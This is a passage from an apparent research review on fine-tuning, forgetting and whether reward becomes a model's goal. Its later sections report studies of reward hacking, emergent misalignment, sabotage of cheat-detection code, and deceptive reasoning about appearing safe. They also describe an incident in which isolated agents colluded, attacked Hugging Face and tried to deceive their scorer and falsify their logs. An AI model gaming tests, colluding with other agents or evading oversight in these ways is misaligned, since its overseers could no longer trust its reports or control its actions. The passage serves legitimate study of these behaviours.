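| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

InfoSFT concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns a moderate probability. It ignores tokens the model already predicts confidently and gives little weight to those that would require a large change. On science questions from Shenfeld's research, it gave a better trade-off between learning new skills and keeping old ones than SFT or DFT. It did so without rewards, on-policy answers or negative examples, so on-policy training is not the only way to limit forgetting.

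The method may still have trouble teaching unfamiliar facts. It gives a name with a probability of 0.001 more than nine times the weight that DFT would, but less than a hundredth of the weight that SFT would.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe such weights as changes to the target. Any loss on a token has the same gradient as cross-entropy with some target, and that target equals the model's probabilities minus the gradient. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three options and the label is the third, the SFT target is 0, 0 and 1. The DFT target is 0.63, 0.18 and 0.19, which is mostly the model's own output, so an improbable label hardly changes the model.

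Xie and colleagues fill the rest of the target with a blend of the model's probabilities and a teacher's. If the label is improbable, the teacher's probabilities can still correct the model. They report that this method consistently beat the alternatives in ten combinations of models and reasoning data.

### Circuits and wording

A change in outputs can predict forgetting without explaining how the network loses old skills. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They changed details of chemistry questions, such as the molecule, and copied the activity of selected heads from one version of a question to the other. This identified a set of heads, called a circuit, that could switch the model's answer.

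In the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit contained 297 heads, about half of all its heads. About 68 percent of them remained in the circuit after RL, compared with 52 percent after SFT. The RL model also kept more of its old skills, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that how far a model's outputs have moved from the original's may not reliably indicate what it has forgotten.

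Three limitations weaken the evidence against Shenfeld's account. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on old tasks, while Shenfeld's result concerns KL on the new one. They also trained their RL model starting from their SFT model, so the comparison shows the effect of adding RL after SFT, not of replacing SFT with RL. The circuits came from questions about chemistry, the new task, so preserving them does not directly explain how the model kept its other skills.

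*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how correct labels could cause forgetting through wording alone. Suppose a model can answer "yes", "yeah", "no" or "nope", and starts with no preference between words of the same meaning. In a new task, the teacher always writes "yes" for positive answers but alternates between "no" and "nope" for negative ones. On this task, SFT might raise the score of "yes" by 0.1, lower that of "yeah" by 0.1 and leave those of "no" and "nope" unchanged on average.

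Before SFT, an old question about the same topic might have scores of 0.45 for both positive words and 0.50 for both negative ones, so the model correctly answers in the negative. After SFT, "yes" scores 0.55, so the model incorrectly answers "yes", even though every training label was right.

RL rewards "yes" and "yeah" equally. If the two words start equally probable, their probabilities rise equally, and the model develops no preference for either. Liang and colleagues prove, for a simple one-layer model under specific conditions, that SFT causes errors on the old task while RL causes none. The proof assumes that the model has no initial preference and that training uses exact average updates. Language models already have strong preferences about wording, and sampled updates are noisy, so the proof does not establish how much of their forgetting this effect explains. The result is consistent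 with Shenfeld's digit experiment, in which two arbitrary but correct sets of labels led to different trade-offs.

### New skills or better use of old ones

Retaining old skills and improving at a new task may depend on different parts of RL. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary SFT on the model's own correct answers performed worse than GRPO, but DFT, which weights the same answers differently, did not. Training on on-policy text was therefore not enough to match GRPO without the change in weighting.

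In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. For each problem, they compared one reference solution, three solutions from a stronger model and four from the model being trained. A reward determined each solution's advantage, as in GRPO, and they limited the updates from improbable tokens. On a standard mathematics test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 46.5 percent before training, 60.7 after SFT, 66.0 after GRPO and 70.5 after the combined method. Adding the stronger model's solutions to ordinary SFT gave 60.4, so those solutions alone did not cause the improvement. Comparing solutions seems to have helped, even though half of them did not come from the model being trained.

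However, the ranking depends on the model. For a DeepSeek mathematics model with 7 billion weights, SFT raised the score on the same test from 42.7 to 46.5 percent, the combined method to 44.8 and GRPO to 43.4.

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Yang Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many.

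An example with two problems shows how RL can raise the average success rate with one attempt but lower it with many. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 30 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 percent. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model has only a 23 percent chance of solving the second.

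In Yue's experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. Those solutions can contain methods that the model would almost never produce itself, whereas policy-gradient training uses only the model's own samples.

A model given many attempts can also succeed by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue's group read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues also required another model to approve the reasoning, the RL-trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, however many attempts they allowed.

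Longer RL may also give different results. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. On other tasks, mostly ones the starting model already did well, its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts stayed level or fell. Fang Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models lost more of the base model's rare solutions than they gained in new ones.

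Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test using invented functions that rearrange text. They first taught a model the individual functions, then trained it with RL on combinations of two. After RL, the model could solve longer combinations, but supervised training on correct answers to the same training problems did not teach it to do this. The reward and the way RL used failures seem to have mattered here, as well as the training text.

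Both sides could be right if a new skill consists of familiar steps. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never include a success. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90 percent, the model solves the whole problem 59 percent of the time. The solution is then new in practice, although the base model could already perform each step.

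Khan and colleagues' results complicate the picture further. The table gives their small model's success on mathematics problems.

| Training | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 62.0% |
| SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Answers from ten versions of the model | 62.8% | 74.0% |

The base model did not catch up with GRPO in 100 attempts. The training without rewards did just as well as GRPO, so varied answers close to the model's own could account for the advantage over SFT in this case. The base model gained surprisingly little from 99 extra attempts, which may reflect how its answers were sampled.

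### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, even a poor reward might sometimes help. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested extreme cases in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measuring its score on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by about 29 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers by about 24, and rewarding at random by about 21. Llama and OLMo models gained much less from the wrong-answer and random rewards, or got worse.

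Shao and colleagues suggest that training reinforced a useful behavior the Qwen model already had. Before training, about 65 percent of its answers included Python code as part of the reasoning, although the model could not run the code. These answers were correct more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to above 90 percent.

A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so its advantages should cancel on average and leave the model unchanged. Shao's group attributes the change to GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. After that, positive advantages no longer raise its probability, but negative ones still lower it. A token at 0.85 cannot reach its limit, because that would require a probability of 1.02. The limit therefore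 holds back rare tokens more than common ones, which favours what the model already tends to do. When the group removed the effect of the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

On-policy training can raise a score even when the reward contains no information about the task. In a comparison of SFT with RL on a Qwen model, an improvement attributed to the reward might therefore have occurred with random rewards too.

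Mingqi Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2025, that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 percent of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word for more than half of the 500 problems, while a Llama model could do so for only a few percent. On new arithmetic problems that the researchers generated so that no model could have memorized them, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

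## Whether reward and labels become a model's goals, 2022–2026

People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to training a dog. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits learns to sit in order to get biscuits. By this comparison, a language model trained on rewards would answer well in order to be rewarded, and would cheat if cheating got it more reward.

In standard policy-gradient training, the model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and the score scales a change to the model's weights. The score is not an input to the model, and the text it reads before its next answer need not mention how the last one scored. This differs from training a dog with biscuits, because the dog tastes the biscuit and liked biscuits before training began.

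Punishment is an even worse comparison, because whether a score makes an answer more or less probable depends on the other scores. Under GRPO, a score of 0.6 makes an answer more probable if its group averages 0.4 and less probable if the group averages 0.8.

(Some models do read feedback. The checking program in Chu's card game replied to each attempt, and a coding agent sees the output of the tests it runs. A model can respond to this feedback as it can to any other text, but the feedback is separate from the number in the weight update, and the two can disagree.)

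This section distinguishes three claims about a model. Training reinforced the model for an action if it made that action more probable, which is a fact about the model's past. The model predicts a score if it estimates how a scorer will judge something, which it can learn to do from text alone. It wants a high score, in the sense used here, only if it would choose the score over what usually accompanies it, such as a finished task. This last claim is about behaviour, not feelings, and testing it requires situations in which finishing the task does not earn the highest score.

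### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training a model with reward does not generally make reward the model's goal. Suppose engineers train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press triggers a weight update that strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were presumably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training will not have reinforced it for thinking about buttons. It may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish away.

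Turner argued that models need not pursue reward just because training selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. If reward arrives exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects for getting rubbish into the bin as strongly as it selects for reward.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) makes the same case in terms of selection. In its version of the dog comparison, a trainer asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the trainer has a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever received a biscuit. This comparison is closer to how models are trained, but breeding keeps or discards whole dogs, whereas a gradient step adjusts every weight by an amount that depends on how that weight affected the probability of the action.

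Ringer applies the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still went to the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The agent's success in training showed only that it had been reinforced for reaching the coin, not that it wanted the coin.

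Ringer also concludes that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. The mechanism does not support so strong a conclusion.

### How a model could come to aim at its score

A model can work out how a program will calculate its score without seeing the score. Language models are trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, and a programming task often includes some of the tests.

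Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 tasks, and on 50 of them a faulty check rejects correct work but accepts a trick. A model that always does the task properly earns the reward 950 times, while one that works out what the check will accept can earn it all 1,000 times. Training cannot favour either model on the 950 tasks where they behave identically, but it favours the second on the other 50. Turner's point about selection therefore holds fully only if the checks are never wrong.

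But training can reinforce only behaviour the model produces, so it will rarely strengthen a trick the model almost never uses. This supports Turner's argument, because a robot that never presses the button gets no update from pressing it. It is weaker protection for a language model, which may already have learned the trick from its pretraining text.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model might learn a general aim instead of a separate trick for each task because training reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought in more situations. It contrasts models that seek to do well in training for its own sake with schemers, which do so only to serve a long-term goal. A schemer must also reason that it should stop seeking high scores when they no longer serve that goal. Redwood Research thinks this extra reasoning might atrophy because training never uses it. But it might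 not, since a computation that never affects the output gets no gradient, just as the delta rule leaves the weight on an absent cue unchanged. The reasoning would fade only if something else weakened it, such as a gradual decay of all weights or updates made for other reasons.

Another route is for the network to learn from rewards as it runs. A network that takes no input can be trained by REINFORCE to pull whichever of two levers gives a reward. If the reward moves to the other lever after training, the network keeps pulling the old one because it receives no information about the change. In 2016 Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues trained recurrent networks that also received their previous choices and rewards as inputs, over many games with different odds. These networks learned to try the levers and settle on the better one, even in new games with their weights fixed.

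Training reinforced the second kind of network for using reward to choose its actions, so in a practical sense it does pursue reward. Reward was an explicit input in these experiments, which it usually is not for a language model. The experiments still show that training can produce a network with a goal even when the training rule has none. Turner restricted his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods, but that does not exclude these networks, which were trained with policy gradients. He also said he had not yet analysed what pretraining would change.

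### Turner's reply on reward hacking

Language models later became known for exploiting their tests. Turner argued that almost all of the "reward hacking" observed up to then was specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass, for instance by writing the expected test outputs into its program. He distinguished this from reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. Some readers had taken the exploits as proof that reward had become the models' goal, but a model may repeat a trick because training reinforced the trick, without pursuing any further goal.

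His main evidence was a 2024 study in which Anthropic trained versions of Claude on increasingly serious kinds of cheating and then gave them a chance to change their own reward code. The models did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that a model would learn about reward only after training had formed its other habits. A pretrained language model already knows the concept, so it can reason about reward from the first updates, and those updates can reinforce that reasoning. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

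He proposed a test with three conditions. Across varied tasks, the model would have to choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing it without reward more than 70 percent of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary training, not from instructions to maximize reward.

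Turner's distinction is sound, but many cases fall between his two categories. A model can leave the reward code unchanged and still choose each answer by estimating what the grader will accept. Its behaviour would change if that estimate changed, so it has more than a habit of cheating on tests.

A model's written reasoning does not settle whether reward is its goal. As Turner pointed out, "to get a higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how people write about AI. It could also describe reward as a means to some other end.

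### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Labels, like the coin reward in CoinRun, can be consistent with more than one goal. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

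No training answer mentioned enslaving anyone. Training on the labels made insecure code more probable, and the same changes to the model also made hostile answers more probable. In terms of the influence formula, K between insecure code and hostile answers was large enough for training on one to affect the other, presumably because the pretrained network already represented them as related.

Two variations support this explanation. In one, the answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. In the other, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and it gave hostile answers only with that phrase. The model therefore learned from the context as well as from the answer.

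Inoculation prompting uses this deliberately. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the same answers, and removes the instruction afterwards. Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered English questions in English, but still in capitals.

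The delta rule suggests why. Suppose a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.05 without an instruction and 0.9 with one. The error on that answer is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction leaves little error to change the model's general tendencies. The instruction resembles the noise in Kamin's blocking experiment because it already predicts the answer. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising.

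### Learning to exploit real training tasks

Betley's experiment used insecure code deliberately chosen as the training labels. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that ordinary training tasks could have a similar effect. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were exploitable.

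As the model learned to cheat, its scores on measures of misalignment rose sharply, although it was rewarded only for passing the programming tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. It reasoned deceptively about appearing safe in about half of its answers to questions about its goals. Later training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave on agentic tasks.

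The group then tried telling the model, during reinforcement learning, that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99 percent of attempts, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Training evidently still reinforced the cheating strongly, so a small error cannot fully explain the drop. The group suggests that pretraining links cheating with other bad conduct and that permission breaks the link.

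In the study, the model had to be taught the tricks before it would cheat, so the results do not show how often cheating would arise in normal training. The sabotage also does not show that the model had reward as a goal, because sabotaging a research tool earned it none. It looks more like a change in the general character that the model's outputs express than the pursuit of either reward or the intended goal.

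Telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable may not always prevent emergent misalignment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites work by Jose and Stastny in which documents with that message did not prevent it once a model learned to hack.

### Can labels teach a model its values first?

Developers also try to give a model good values before it can learn bad habits from rewards. Khursheed and colleagues tested how well these values last. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used invented documents and example answers, then reinforcement learning judged by another model. Two of the rules were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made the learning easy to measure. The trained models almost always chose the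 listed cheese or the American company, which the original model rarely did.

Next, they rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, the reward favoured answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to new requests of this kind.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | about the same as the constitution-trained models |
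| Trained on the constitution | 60% | about the same as the original |
| Trained on the constitution, with obedience to it still rewarded on some other prompts | not compared here | 65% |

The original model's rate was 8 percent before this training. The constitution slowed the change, but a version of it without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so the rule was not responsible. In a second experiment, the group trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on tasks that could be passed only by cheating. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, but they cheated less than the original on simpler written tasks unlike those used in training.

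The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. They prefaced 92 percent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, such as by claiming that a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34 percent of its harmful answers. Training on the constitution had taught the models to consider their rules, and the later rewards reinforced whatever reasoning ended in compliance with the request.

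Different versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules. When asked why they preferred American companies, the models gave the reason they had learned, but which reason they had learned made little difference to how much the later training changed them. A model can thus predict the right explanation of its values without that explanation controlling its behavior. These results come from one fairly small model, and explanation and behavior may be more closely connected in larger ones.

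### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

An experimenter can test whether a model aims at its grader's approval by changing what the model expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

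They used two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly kept its promise when, according to the documents, the grader valued honesty, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means would not produce this difference. Its behaviour depended on a prediction about the grader.

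Højmark and colleagues used arbitrary choices of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, to test whether the late version was simply more responsive to documents of any kind. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference during training. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

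Continued reinforcement learning made the models follow what they predicted the grader would reward, even over the stated wishes of their developers. This is the best evidence against Turner's original expectation, but it does not show that the models wanted reward for its own sake. The researchers acknowledge that the test gives the same result for a model that values approval and for one that seeks approval to protect another goal. The results also may not apply to released models, which have had safety training.

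Models can also recognize such tests. In one example the researchers selected, a model's decision to side with users looked loyal, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

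METR, which evaluates AI systems, used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels could overlap, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

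The agents were clearly reasoning about how to pass. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check and that the calculated flag would have passed. The agents therefore acted on a wrong prediction about the scorer, which is hard to explain as a simple habit that training had reinforced.

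Other behaviour fits less well with agents that each wanted a high score. Some agents set up programs to send the others information about the scorer after their own runs had ended, when sending it could no longer help the senders. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag, so it had less to lose, but an agent interested only in its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so training may have reinforced them for helping each other.

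The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to change the record of their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read both. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the models' reasoning. If so, the agents' reinforcement history explains the difference better than a general goal of scoring well, which should have led them to hide both. METR did not investigate how training produced any of this behaviour.

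The incident meets only part of Turner's test. The agents tried hard to deceive what they took to be the scoring process, but many of them had impossible tasks, so they could not choose between finishing the task and getting credit for it. A clearer test would give an agent a task it can do and a scorer that it expects to reject the correct solution.
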